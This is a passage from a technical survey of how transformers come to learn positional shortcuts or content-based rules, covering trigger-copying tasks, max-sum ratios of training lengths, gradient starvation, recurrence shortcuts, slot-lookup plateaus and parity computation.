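The shortcut is twice as strong as the induction head with one filler length, but about half as strong with six. Kawata and colleagues trained networks on these two sets of lengths, with a vocabulary of 16 tokens and two triggers, and plotted the attention matrices. After training on length 3 alone, the link from position 9 to position 5 stood out and the trigger links were comparatively weak. After training on lengths 3 to 8, the trigger links were the strongest, and there were many faint positional links.

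The positional shortcut in this network is a list of position pairs, not a general rule for finding the middle. If the second trigger appears at a position where it never appeared in training, the positional term adds nothing to any score. This also explains why variety in training lengths weakens the shortcut so much. The network has to divide its strength among the lengths, which would be unnecessary if it could represent "half of the current position" in one association.

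### How varied the lengths have to be

Kawata and colleagues measure the variety of the training lengths by the *max-sum ratio*, which compares the strongest positional link with the total that goes into the content link:

R = max [q(ℓ)/ℓ] / Σ [q(ℓ)/ℓ].

The definition divides by ℓ because attention is spread evenly at the start of training. In a longer sequence, the answer gets a smaller share of the attention, so the example contributes less to both terms. Using ℓ instead of 2ℓ + 3 is simpler and changes the ratio by at most a constant factor.

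If all training sequences have three fillers in each place, there is only one link and R = 1. For lengths from 3 to 8 with equal probability, the factor of 1/6 cancels, and

R = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) = 0.333 / 1.218 ≈ 0.27.

The ratio also depends on where the range lies. The ranges 3 to 8 and 13 to 18 both contain six lengths, but the second gives R ≈ 0.20 because 1/13 and 1/18 are closer together than 1/3 and 1/8. The lowest possible value with six lengths is 1/6.

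For training on unlimited data, the main theorem establishes two thresholds for R, both proportional to 1/n. When R is below the lower threshold, the trained network generalizes to all filler lengths. When R is above the upper one, the network fails on at least one test sequence. The proof builds such a sequence by taking the training length with the strongest positional link, keeping the total length the same and moving the first trigger well away from its usual place. All the fillers are the same token, so the misplaced attention produces that token as the answer.

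The thresholds fall as n grows because the content link weakens. The positional link has strength max q(ℓ)/T(ℓ), and the content link has strength (1/n) Σ q(ℓ)/T(ℓ), so content is stronger roughly when R is less than 1/n. The theorem gives this 1/n scaling but not the constants. It predicts that a data set with ten triggers needs much more varied lengths than one with two, but it does not determine whether a particular value such as 0.27 is low enough. Its failure clause is also weak, since one bad sequence is enough to satisfy it.

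A second theorem extends the result to finite data, given enough examples. The number sufficient for the step on A grows with N³ and, if K lengths are equally likely, in proportion to K. For the step on V, it grows with N⁵, and longer fillers increase it further. These bounds are very conservative. For a vocabulary of 16, N⁵ is already more than a million, yet the networks in the plotted example learned from 8,192 sequences. The bounds do suggest that training on more lengths requires more data, since each length becomes rarer.

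Longer sequences also take more computation. Attention compares every position with every other, so the cost of processing a sequence grows with the square of its length. Kawata and colleagues asked which distribution of lengths keeps R at or below 1/n at the lowest average cost, taking ℓ² as the cost of a sequence. The answer is to use lengths 1 to n with probabilities proportional to the length:

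q(ℓ) = ℓ / (1 + 2 + … + n).

This makes q(ℓ)/ℓ the same for every length, so each length supplies 1/n of the total and no positional link is stronger than the others. A distribution with fewer than n lengths cannot meet the condition, and one with longer lengths would take more computation. The next table compares this distribution with two uniform ones for n = 5, where R must not exceed 0.2.

| Probabilities | Lengths needed | Average of ℓ² |
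|---|---|---|
| Equal, starting at length 1 | 1 to 83 | 2,338 |
| Equal, starting at length 5 | 5 to 12 | 77.5 |
| Proportional to length | 1 to 5 | 15 |

Starting a uniform distribution of sequence lengths at 1 is inefficient because very short sequences create strong positional links. To dilute these links, the number of lengths has to grow exponentially with the number of triggers. The most efficient distribution avoids this problem by making short sequences rare.

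This result is only a guide to the shape of the distribution. It minimizes the computation per sequence without accounting for the number of sequences, and Kawata and colleagues note that another objective could change the answer. It also assumes a threshold of exactly 1/n. The proof of the main theorem requires at least four fillers in each place, so it does not cover the lengths 1 to 3 that the optimal distribution uses.

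### Accuracy and types of error

To test the theory, Kawata and colleagues trained the one-layer network on uniform ranges of filler lengths, trying every range with a minimum and a larger maximum between 3 and 15. In each test sequence, the total number of fillers was even and matched some training length, but the first trigger was in the wrong place. They recorded accuracy on 1,024 such sequences for each range and mapped the results.

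For a given minimum, accuracy tended to rise as the maximum rose. The networks needed a higher maximum to generalize when there were more possible triggers. Both results agree with the theory.

The networks also made the two kinds of error that the theory predicts. One was to output the middle token, which became less common as the gap between the minimum and maximum widened.

The other error is to output the token at the position where the answer stood in the shortest training sequences, regardless of where the second trigger is. It comes from the cross terms in the gradient step, which link tokens with positions. One of them links the trigger token with the positions where answers usually stand. The resulting preference doesn't depend on the length of the current sequence, and it is strongest for the answer position of the shortest training length because of the factor 1/T. Like the content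 link, it has to be learned separately for each trigger, so it becomes weaker relative to the middle-token link as the number of triggers grows. Another cross term links the final position with whatever follows a trigger, which helps the correct answer.

The count of each error type is an upper estimate of how often the networks used the corresponding shortcut, because the token at the wrong position is sometimes the same as the answer. The accuracy maps probably make the networks look slightly better than the theorem's standard would, because the tests left out sequences of the shortest training length. A uniform distribution produces the strongest positional link at that length, which is also the length of the theorem's example of failure.

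### Full training and the limits of the proof

Two gradient steps from zero differ greatly from ordinary training. The proof also assumes that the step on V leaves the predicted probabilities close to uniform, but the experiments used learning rates of 1,000 for V and 10,000 for A, which are far too large for that. Theory and experiment therefore agree somewhat beyond the conditions of the proof, but the experiments still used the same two-step procedure.

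Kawata and colleagues removed most of these simplifications in a further experiment. They trained three-layer transformers with separate query and key matrices, ordinary feed-forward layers between the attention layers and no previous-token block in the input. They trained all parameters together with AdamW, a standard variant of gradient descent with weight decay. The vocabulary had 32 tokens and one trigger. The shortest fillers ranged from 4 to 20 tokens and the longest from 4 to 40. Wider ranges again led to higher accuracy on unequal fillers and fewer positional errors of both kinds. The change from shortcut to rule was more gradual than in the one-layer network.

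This experiment is the best evidence that the effect of varied lengths does not depend on the two-step simplification. However, it used only one trigger, so it could not test the prediction that more triggers make the rule harder to learn. Training also stopped as soon as accuracy on sequences with equal fillers exceeded 90%, so the maps show which rule the networks followed when they first became good at the task. Longer training might have changed that rule.

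The previous-token block supplies half of the induction head, so the one-layer network does not have to learn it. The two-layer networks in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) had to learn this half themselves, and their first layer came to attend to the previous position. Looking one place back is a positional operation, so even the content-based rule depends on position in an ordinary transformer. The content link can also do little until the first layer works, whereas a positional link such as "from 9 to 5" is useful immediately. Training might therefore favour the shortcut more than the one-layer theory predicts. Kawata and colleagues leave the joint learning of the two layers as an open problem.

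### More data or more varied data

Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, had already found a sharp change from positional to content-based attention, but with a different cause. They studied a "student" attention layer that learns to imitate a "teacher" attention mechanism. The tokens are random vectors, and the teacher's output at each position is a weighted average of them. A fraction ω of the weighting depends only on the tokens' positions and the rest on their content. The main example has two tokens and ω = 0.3. The positional part gives 60% of its weight to the token at the same position and 40% to the other.

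The student can attend by position, by content or by a mixture of the two. Cui and colleagues calculated where its training loss has minima when the number of examples n and the token dimension d are both very large. They found two important minima. At the positional minimum, the student's weights align with the positional codes and not at all with the teacher's content weights. At the content minimum, they align with the content weights and not with the positional codes. The positional minimum has the lower training loss when the ratio α = n/d is below a critical value, and the content minimum does when α is above it. This critical value generally increases with ω, because a teacher that relies more on position gives the student less evidence about content.

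Attending to content also helped on new data. Cui and colleagues compared the student with a simple linear model that learns one fixed set of weights for each position and so cannot use content. In the main example, the student did worse than this baseline as long as the positional minimum was the better one. It did better only with more data, at or above the value of α where the content-based minimum became the better one.

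The positional solution in this model leaves an error on the training examples because the teacher uses content. More examples make that error easier to distinguish from noise, so more data of the same kind can make the content-based solution preferable. In the trigger task, the middle-token rule has no training error for more data to reveal. Kawata and colleagues' main theorem already assumes unlimited data, and a network can still learn the shortcut if sequence lengths vary too little. A greater variety of sequences helps, even though the shortcut still fits all of them.

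Neither analysis proves what a network does over a complete training run. Cui and colleagues compare the losses at the minima without establishing which minimum gradient descent will reach. In their main experiments, they had to start the student close to the minimum they wanted. For the content-based minimum, they started it at the teacher's weights, which a real learner would not know. From random starting points, some runs reached one of the two minima and others got stuck elsewhere. Kawata and colleagues do follow training, but only for two steps.

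*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) finds a similar jump for heads that copy tokens. It uses a Bayesian analysis to work out which parameters are most probable given the data. At a critical amount of training data, one solution abruptly replaces another as the better one. This supports the idea that a mechanism can become favourable suddenly, but this analysis too concerns the best solution, not the path that gradient descent takes.

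Positional attention does not always indicate a shortcut, either. Cui and colleagues also trained a small transformer to report how many times each token in a sequence occurs, so that A, B, B, C becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. They obtained one solution whose attention hardly depended on the tokens and another whose attention varied with them, both with a test accuracy close to 100%. In the first, the attention layer gathers the tokens in a fixed way and the rest of the network compares them. An attention pattern alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a network has learned the intended rule.

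### Relative positions

Kawata and colleagues' network encodes *absolute* positions, such as "ninth in the sequence". Many large language models instead use *rotary position embeddings*, which rotate each vector that an attention head compares by an angle proportional to its position. Position then affects the attention score through the distance between two tokens. Kawata and colleagues leave open which shortcuts such *relative* encodings would produce, and *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) criticises the studies of induction heads it reviews for neglecting the role of rotary embeddings.

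In the trigger task, the distance from the second trigger back to the answer is one more than the number of fillers between them. If every training sequence has three fillers before the first trigger and three after the answer, "copy the token four places back" and "copy the middle token" both give the right answer. If the network is then tested with five fillers before the first trigger and three after the answer, the second trigger is at position 11 and the answer at position 7. Copying from four places back is still correct, but copying the middle token, at position 6, is wrong. A test that changes only the first group of fillers would therefore miss the distance-based shortcut, and the experimenter has to change the number of fillers in the second group to expose it.

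Varying the filler length in training affects this shortcut more than the absolute one. No single distance is right for sequences with both three and eight fillers, so using a fixed distance starts to produce training errors. To copy the middle token, the network would have to work out the sequence's length and choose the distance to match.

*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) examines this difficulty in transformers that must reproduce a whole sequence. To copy by position, a transformer must look back by a distance that depends on the sequence's length. The paper proves that one attention layer with standard positional encodings, including rotary ones, cannot do this perfectly, but that two layers with rotary embeddings can for a wide range of lengths. It infers that training, and not only limited expressive power, steers transformers away from position-based copying. Training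 has the opposite effect on Kawata and colleagues' network when the filler lengths vary little.

The two results are compatible because the positional rule is much easier to learn with absolute codes. In Kawata and colleagues' network, each positional link is a single matrix entry that one gradient step can create. With rotary embeddings, two layers must work together to find the right distance. The proof that suitable parameters exist does not show that gradient descent could find them easily. If transformers with rotary embeddings do not learn position-based copying, the reason may be that this algorithm is hard to learn, and they could still learn an easier shortcut, such as copying from a fixed distance.

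Rotary embeddings also affect whether a head attends by position or by content. They rotate different parts of each vector at different frequencies, and the slowly rotating parts change little with distance, which makes them suitable for comparing content. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) proves that positional behaviour and content-based behaviour, which it calls symbolic, are mutually exclusive in a head. It also found that limiting the frequencies available to a head could control its accuracy, and that heads with access to low frequencies could do well on content-based tasks. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) describes a test that distinguishes the two behaviours by rearranging the input tokens. A positional head keeps attending to the same places, while a symbolic head's attention moves with the tokens. The paper applies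 scores based on this test to a 12-layer transformer with rotary embeddings. Such scores could be used to check whether varied filler lengths also shift heads from position to content in models with rotary embeddings.

In some copying tasks, the intended rule depends on position. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) points out that when a network has to copy a sequence with repeated tokens, finding an earlier occurrence of the current token may not determine which occurrence to continue from. The trigger task avoids this problem because fillers are never triggers, so only one earlier position can match. With repeated triggers, a network that relied on content alone could fail even on its training data. Training on more varied lengths, which suppresses positional links, would not prevent this failure.

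## The order in which shortcuts and rules are learned

Kawata and colleagues' two-step analysis shows which mechanism has an early advantage, but not whether that advantage lasts. This depends largely on how much loss remains once the network has learned the shortcut. If the shortcut gives the correct answer on every training example, almost no loss remains to drive further learning, and the network may never learn the rule. Learning the rule would reduce the loss further only when the shortcut fails on some examples. Small transformers have relied on such partial shortcuts for thousands of training steps before they stopped using them.

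### How much loss a shortcut leaves

If a network gives probability p to the correct token, its loss is −ln p, and the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's output score is −(1 − p). The gradients for the other tokens' scores add up to 1 − p. Parameters affect the loss only through these scores, so when 1 − p is small, the gradient is small for every parameter, including those that could implement the rule.

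The table shows this for three hypothetical shortcuts. The second predicts 12 of the 13 numbers in a sequence but leaves the other to a guess among 127 possibilities. The third narrows every answer to three equally likely candidates.

| Shortcut | Average loss | Average of 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every correct answer probability 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Does so for 12 predictions in 13 and guesses the other | 0.38 | 0.09 |
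| Leaves three candidates each time | 1.10 | 0.67 |

The first shortcut leaves very little loss for the rule to reduce. The second leaves a moderate loss, but nearly 98% of it comes from a single prediction. The third leaves a large loss on every example.

A network won't necessarily find the rule just because its shortcut still leaves some error. Chou and Hoang's one-layer networks kept using a shortcut that was wrong on a tenth of their training examples. The accounting shows how much a network could gain by switching to the rule, but not whether small training steps would lead it there.

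### Gradient starvation

*Gradient starvation* occurs when a network learns one feature slowly, or not at all, because it already fits the same examples using another feature. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which analysed classes whose examples contain a common feature and a rarer one. The network learns the common feature first. Examples with both features then produce little gradient, so it learns the rare one more slowly.

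*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) showed the effect with two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The points were then shifted slightly, which opened a narrow gap between the classes and made the horizontal coordinate enough to separate them. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, even though this put its boundary very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay and dropout did not restore the curved boundary. Neither did Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's steps according to the recent size of its gradients.

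Their theorem covers a simplified case with two classes and two features that overlap in the examples. It treats the network's output as a linear function of its parameters, an approximation that suits very wide networks. Write s₁ and s₂ for the strengths of the features in the data, with s₁ the larger, and z₂* for the trained network's response to the weaker feature. Then

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0.

When the stronger feature gets even stronger, the network therefore ends up using the weaker one less, even though the weaker one is just as informative as before.

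Pezeshki and colleagues also tested networks on coloured images of handwritten digits. The networks had to tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour matched the label in 90% of one part of the training data and 80% of the other, but in only 10% of the test data. An ordinary network reached 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% on the test data.

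That result alone is weak evidence of starvation, because colour was the better predictor in training. A second network, which Pezeshki and colleagues trained with a penalty on large output scores instead of weight decay, provides better evidence. The penalty stops the network from becoming so confident that solved examples lose their gradient. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%, and the network still responded to colour when the images contained no digit, so it had learned both shape and colour. However, the researchers chose the strength of the penalty using the test environment. The experiment therefore shows that the training images contained usable information about shape, but not that the penalty would work when nobody knows what the shortcut is.

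Their chess thought experiment is closer to the trigger task. A network is trained on a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Following the arrows and playing chess both give zero training loss, so a network that has learned to follow the arrows gets no further training signal to learn chess. In the trigger task, the same effect could preserve whatever lead the positional links gained in the first training steps.

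When the easier solution is only partly right, learning can proceed in stages. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on random sequences in which each token's probability depended only on the token before it, with new probabilities for every sequence. The networks started with uniform predictions, then favoured the tokens that had been most common in the sequence so far. Later they switched rapidly to basing predictions on how often each token had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. Edelman and colleagues also found evidence that the intermediate solution delayed the final one.

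### Shortcuts in recurrences

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, studied a shortcut that works at some positions in a sequence but is unavailable at others. They trained transformers to continue sequences in which each number is a fixed combination of the previous ones, taken as a remainder on division by 127. The simplest three-term rule adds the last three numbers:

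q(t) = q(t−1) + q(t−2) + q(t−3).

Subtracting the same equation for q(t−1), as in Dong's adding task with K = 3, gives the shortcut

q(t) = 2q(t−1) − q(t−4).

It uses two earlier numbers instead of three, but one of them is further back. The table shows a check of it on the sequence 1, 2, 3, 6, 11, 20.

| Number to predict | Rule | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 4th (6) | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | Not available |
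| 5th (11) | 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 | 2 × 6 − 1 = 11 |
| 6th (20) | 3 + 6 + 11 = 20 | 2 × 11 − 2 = 20 |

On sequences that follow the rule from the start, the shortcut can't predict the fourth number, because it would need a number before the first, but it always agrees with the rule from the fifth on. It therefore has no conflict inputs on these sequences. In that respect it is closer to the efficient algorithms of Liu and colleagues than to the middle-token shortcut, which gives wrong answers on valid inputs. Dong's sequences did contain conflict inputs, because some of their tokens were not sums.

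Chen and colleagues define a shortcut's *delay* as the number of initial predictions for which it is unavailable. If the rule looks back k positions and the shortcut k′, the delay is k′ − k. The shortcut above has a delay of 4 − 3 = 1. Another of their rules,

q(t) = 2q(t−1) + 6q(t−2) + 9q(t−3),

has the shortcut q(t) = 16q(t−2) + 81q(t−6), with a delay of 3. Every rule of this type whose last coefficient isn't zero has some shortcut, because its sequences eventually repeat and a network could copy the number from one full cycle earlier. But the cycle may be longer than any training sequence.

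The longer the shortcut's delay, the more loss it leaves. With a three-term rule, a sequence of 16 numbers has 13 predictions. A shortcut with a delay of 1 covers 12 of them, while one with a delay of 9 covers only 4.

Chen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on three-term rules with different delays and tracked test accuracy at each position. They report three patterns:

- With short delays, such as 1 or 3, the networks readily learned the shortcut but struggled to learn the original rule.
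- With delays of 5 and 7, they learned the shortcut first and the rule later.
- With long delays, such as 13, they learned the rule directly.

This fits the loss accounting, but the tasks differed in their recurrence coefficients as well as their delays. The boundary between the last two patterns is also unclear. Chen and colleagues count a delay of 9 as long when they describe the accuracy curves, but when they examined a network with that delay more closely, they found that it used the shortcut at late positions.

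Where both formulas were available, accuracy on valid sequences couldn't show which one a network used. Chen and colleagues therefore fed the networks independent random numbers, on which the two formulas usually disagree, and looked for the linear formula that best matched the outputs. In one network with a delay of 1, the best match was the original rule at the earliest positions and the shortcut afterwards.

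To discourage the shortcut, the researchers multiplied the loss on the first prediction by 40. In a sequence with 13 predictions, this raises the first one's share of the total weight from 8% to 77%. The change suppressed the shortcut phase for the two rules shown, which have delays of 1 and 3, and accuracy at all positions was then consistent with the networks having learned the original rule. A test on random inputs confirmed this for a network with a delay of 1. The change also slowed learning at later positions, where the shortcut would have been easier.

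Removing a shortcut can also leave the network unable to learn the rule. The four-term rules that Chen and colleagues' transformers learned all had a two-term shortcut. On four-term rules without one, the networks either memorized the training sequences without generalizing or failed to fit even those. On mixed sequences from two three-term rules, the networks reached about 95% accuracy overall if at least one rule had a shortcut with a delay of 1, but they failed at the first prediction. With longer delays, no network generalized. Speeding up or slowing down the shortcut may therefore matter less than whether the network can learn the rule at all in the time available.

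### A plateau with a calculable height

In the recurrence task, the shortcut fails at known positions. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (Liao and Liang, 2026) studies a shortcut that fails unpredictably, which limits the share of answers a network relying on it can get right. The transformers in the study read documents made of short statements, each assigning a value to an attribute of an entity, such as "lamp, colour, red". An entity and attribute together form a *slot*. At the end of the document, the network has to give the current value of one slot. The actual vocabulary is a set of arbitrary symbols for 200 entities, 8 attributes and 512 values, and every document makes new assignments, so memorizing facts doesn't help.

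The document repeats the old value of the slot that the question is about several times, then gives its new value once. Some statements about other slots follow, and then the question. If a document contains three statements that the lamp is red and then one that it is blue, the answer is blue.

Each statement takes four tokens, in the order entity, attribute, value and separator, and the question takes another four. If D statements come between the last update and the question, 4D + 5 tokens follow the answer, however long the document is. A network can therefore copy the token at a fixed distance from the end without using the question. This positional shortcut is right whenever D matches that distance. If D is equally likely to take any of n values, the shortcut's best possible accuracy is 1/n. That is 1/3 for D from 1 to 3 and 1/17 for D from 8 to 24.

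Liao and Liang trained eight-layer transformers with 26 million parameters, and some of the networks levelled off very close to the ceiling. Two networks with three possible distances reached accuracies of 0.3255 and 0.3253, about 98% of their ceiling of 1/3. Both came from runs in which the old value was stated only twice. Liao and Liang left these runs out of their main analysis because most of the networks never learned to look up slots. Networks with more possible distances fell further short of their ceilings. One in the main analysis, with seven distances, levelled off at 73% of its ceiling.

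The positional shortcut would produce accuracy near 1/3, but a network with that accuracy could also have learned something else. Liao and Liang therefore tested whether a network could predict a value that the document had already stated for the same slot, which requires matching slots. During the plateaus, the networks predicted at most 4.6% of these values correctly. Afterwards, accuracy on this test jumped above 95% between one evaluation and the next, and accuracy on the final question rose to 100%.

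The main analysis covers 75 runs, one for each combination of five repetition counts, five ranges of D and three seeds. The table gives the average training step at which the loss fell most steeply, which was a few hundred steps before a network passed the slot-matching test.

| Statements of the old value | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,500 | 6,100 | 4,220 |
| 5 | 1,740 | 2,660 | 1,960 |
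| 8 | 740 | 1,180 | 820 |
| 12 | 400 | 420 | 400 |
| 16 | 400 | 400 | 375 |

More repetition led the networks to learn slot matching earlier in every seed, up to 12 repetitions. Networks that learned slot matching quickly never reached the positional ceiling. The last two averages for the third seed exclude three runs in which the measurement failed.

Liao and Liang suggest that the solutions compete and that the outcome depends on how fast each reduces the loss, though they don't claim to have isolated the cause. Their training set-up may explain the effect of repetition. The loss covered every token, not just the final answer, so the model could practise slot matching on each statement about a slot that had already appeared. Documents with three repetitions had about 22 such statements out of 50, since they contained about 28 different slots. Those with 16 repetitions contained only about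 nine slots, so they had about 41 such statements.

The ceiling also affects how much the network can gain by leaving the shortcut, but it did not predict the timing by itself. The timing also varied a lot between individual runs. With three repetitions and D between 8 and 24, the steepest fall came at step 3,400 for the first seed and step 9,600 for the second. The average timing over several runs was reproducible, but the timing for a particular configuration was less so.

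### Which rule replaced the shortcut

Once a network can find the right slot, it still has to choose between the slot's values. One rule takes the most recent value and another takes the rarest. In the training documents, the new value always comes last and appears only once, so both rules select it. All 75 networks reached an accuracy of at least 0.999 on documents of this kind, but they could have done so with either rule.

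To distinguish the rules, Liao and Liang edited documents to swap how many times the old and new values appeared. They kept the first statement of the old value and changed the later copies to the new value. The table shows an example with three copies.

| Statement about the lamp | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | red | red |
| 2nd | red | blue |
| 3rd | red | blue |
| 4th | blue | blue |
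| Most recent value | blue | blue |
| Rarest value | blue | red |

The correct answer is still blue, and the document has the same length and layout. The measurement is the change in the network's relative preference for the old value:

Δ = ln[p(old)/p(new)] after the edit − ln[p(old)/p(new)] before it.

A network that favours rare values should have a positive Δ, and one that favours repeated values should have a negative Δ. A network that uses only recency should have a Δ of zero, because the edit doesn't change which value came last. Liao and Liang report the share of up to 400 test documents on which Δ was positive. The next table shows four of the 25 configurations.

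| Statements of the old value | Range of D | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 to 12 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 2 to 8 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 1 to 3 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 2 to 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In 13 of the 25 configurations, the highest and lowest seeds differed by more than 0.3. The largest difference was 0.879, whereas sampling 400 documents would produce a standard error of at most 0.025. Seen alone, each of the two extreme runs would have looked conclusive, but they support opposite conclusions. Testing more documents would not have removed this variation, because it was between networks. Numerical noise doesn't explain it, since repeating a run with the same seed reproduced the training losses exactly.

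However, the share of positive changes doesn't measure their size. In the first row of the table, the typical Δ was about −0.02 for the first seed and −0.001 for the second, so both networks behaved almost as pure recency would predict, despite scores of 0.10 and 0.48. For the third seed, the typical Δ was around 1, so the edit multiplied the odds of the old value by roughly three, though even that need not change the network's answer. The clearest difference between these runs is that one depended noticeably on rarity, while the other two hardly depended on repetition.

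Liao and Liang conclude that the data determined when a mechanism appeared but not which one. The positional shortcut and slot matching have different training losses, so the data create pressure to switch, and the strength of that pressure affects when the switch happens. Recency and rarity always coincide in the data, so the loss favours neither after the switch.

They describe this as *underspecification*, the subject of D'Amour and colleagues' *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022). A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the training kind but differ elsewhere. Models that learn different coextensive rules will do equally well on that data. Whether the trained models differ elsewhere depends on how consistently training picks the same rule. The 80-seed question-formation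 study also found equally accurate runs that differed in this way.

Data can influence the choice between coextensive rules, so the conclusion goes too far if it means otherwise. In Kawata and colleagues' network, the middle-token shortcut and the induction head both fitted every training sequence, but the variety of filler lengths still determined which one prevailed. Liao and Liang's own averages also depend on the data. The share of positive changes was 0.48 with three repetitions, 0.77 with five, 0.86 with eight and 0.96 with 12, before falling to 0.88 with 16. These results suggest that the data changed the odds of each outcome but did not determine the outcome of a particular run. When the rules have equal loss, the choice between them depends on inductive bias, which may be strong in one task and weak in another.

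Liao and Liang looked for further evidence that trading recency for rarity did not affect the loss. The share of positive changes had a standard deviation of up to 0.30 among checkpoints of one run. It changed by up to 0.55 when the training schedule was doubled in length, and by up to 0.88 when the seed was changed. The increase across these three comparisons fits their explanation, but the figures are maxima over different numbers of runs, so the order is only suggestive. They also tried to measure directly whether the loss was flat along the direction that trades recency for rarity. It was, but it was also flat along the directions for seven other measurements, including two that the loss does constrain, and they base no claim on the result.

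### Measuring too early

The same edit gives misleading results before the network has learned to match slots. In 32 of the 75 runs, Δ was positive on fewer than 20% of documents at the last measurement before the switch. These networks could not yet look up a slot's values, so they had no preference for repeated values to measure, even though the result looks like a strong one.

The positional shortcut may explain the result. The edit puts the new value in positions that held the old one. If a network copies from one of those positions, its output shifts towards the new value and Δ becomes negative. Liao and Liang could not confirm this because they did not know which position each network copied from.

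Waiting until the network passes the slot-matching test removes this error but not all others. In one run, the network passed at step 5,000. The share of positive changes was 0.23 at step 6,000 and 0.34 at step 10,000, then rose to 0.86 at step 12,000 and ended at 0.94. Accuracy was perfect the whole time, and the loss did not indicate a change. An experimenter who stopped at step 6,000 would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who stopped at the end. A convincing measurement therefore needs several checkpoints as well as several seeds.

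Liao and Liang don't rule out that some of the variation might disappear with longer training, but in the three configurations with the widest spread, the seeds got no closer between steps 8,000 and 16,000. Doubling the schedule changed some networks a great deal and left others unchanged, and the data gave no way to predict which would change.

Liao and Liang also could not isolate repetition as the cause of the earlier switching, because documents with more repetition had fewer slots and they could not change one without disturbing something else. The initial scale of the attention scores mattered too. When they halved one of the settings that control it, networks trained with 16 repetitions still learned to match slots by step 1,000, but the two trained with three repetitions failed to do so within 16,000 steps. The effect of repetition on timing persisted in networks with four or 12 layers.

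The edited documents are also unlike any in training, where the correct answer never appears more than once before the question. Recency and rarity picked the same answer in every configuration, so the study has no comparison case in which the training data favoured one of them. Such a case would show how much of the variation between seeds arises because the two have equal losses, and how much would occur anyway.

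## What the architecture makes easy to compute

When two rules fit the training data equally well, the architecture can determine which one a network learns. A recurrent network's hidden state favours a small update repeated at every step. A transformer can attend to the whole sequence but has a fixed number of layers, which favours a calculation over many tokens at once. The two kinds of calculation can give the same answers at every length in the training data but different answers on longer sequences. Researchers therefore often tell them apart by testing *length generalization*, correct performance on sequences longer than any in training.

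### Parity in steps and in parallel

A recurrent network can compute the *parity* of a string of bits (whether it has an odd or even number of 1s) by storing one bit and flipping it at every 1. On the string 1, 0, 1, 1, the stored bit goes through odd, odd, even, odd. The same update works for strings of any length.

In 2022, Liu and colleagues worked out parallel alternatives for transformers that are exact at a chosen length T. One treats each symbol as an instruction, here "flip" or "keep", and merges neighbouring instructions in pairs. Each round halves the number of instructions, so 1,024 symbols take ten rounds. This works for every finite automaton, because how the instructions are grouped doesn't affect their combined result.

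A single layer is enough to compute parity. Attention with equal weights computes the fraction of 1s, which gives their number if the length T is known, and a feed-forward network determines whether that number is odd or even. Liu and colleagues extended this approach to a large class of automata. The number of layers no longer depends on T, but the width of the feed-forward network grows in proportion to T.

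| Method | Calculation | Where it is exact |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | Flip a stored bit at each 1 | Every length |
| Merging | Combine neighbouring instructions in L rounds | Up to 2ᴸ symbols |
| Counting | Find the number of 1s and convert it to odd or even | As far as the conversion reaches |

Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, show a limit on how well a small one-layer model can convert the number of 1s in its input into parity. The model's feed-forward network has h hidden units, so its output as a function of the count is a line with at most h bends, which can cross zero at most h + 1 times. Parity changes with every additional 1, so the output must cross zero each time. With eight hidden units, the model therefore cannot compute parity exactly for inputs longer than nine symbols.

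These constructions show what a transformer can represent. Liu and colleagues also trained shallow transformers on many automata and found that the transformers learned parallel solutions. They generalized poorly to new lengths, and with limited supervision they did worse than recurrent networks.

In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) studied a more general task, combining k elements of a mathematical group, such as successive moves of a Rubik's Cube. They proved that a two-layer network without attention needs a width that grows exponentially with k. They also constructed a recurrent network that does the task in k steps and a deeper network that does it in about log k layers, but these constructions don't show that training would find such efficient solutions.

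### How much data each architecture needs

Ebrahimi and colleagues measured how many examples a network needs to learn addition modulo m. The network reads up to L numbers between 0 and m − 1 and has to find the remainder when their sum is divided by m. When m = 2, the task is parity. A larger m gives the network more states to distinguish, and a larger L gives it more steps.

They trained the networks in three formats. For the input 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 with m = 5, these are:

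- *Outcome supervision*, where the network gives only the final answer, 0.
- *Chain of thought*, where it reads the whole input and then writes the partial sums 2, 3, 3, 1, 0.
- *Aligned chain of thought*, where it gives each partial sum as soon as it has read the corresponding number.

The researchers mainly compared a six-layer transformer with two single-layer recurrent networks: an LSTM and a *dense state-space model*, which multiplies its hidden state at each step by a matrix that depends on the current token. For each task, they searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs became nearly perfect on new sequences from the same distribution. The table gives some results for training sets with a uniform mix of lengths from 2 up to a maximum.

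| Task | Transformer, chain of thought | Transformer, aligned | LSTM, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, up to 5 numbers | 36 | 27 | 4 |
| Parity, up to 10 | 198 | 313 | 4 |
| Parity, up to 20 | 744 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Modulo 5, up to 20 | 1,700 | 2 million | 80 |
| Modulo 20, up to 10 | 3,800 | 190,900 | 934 |

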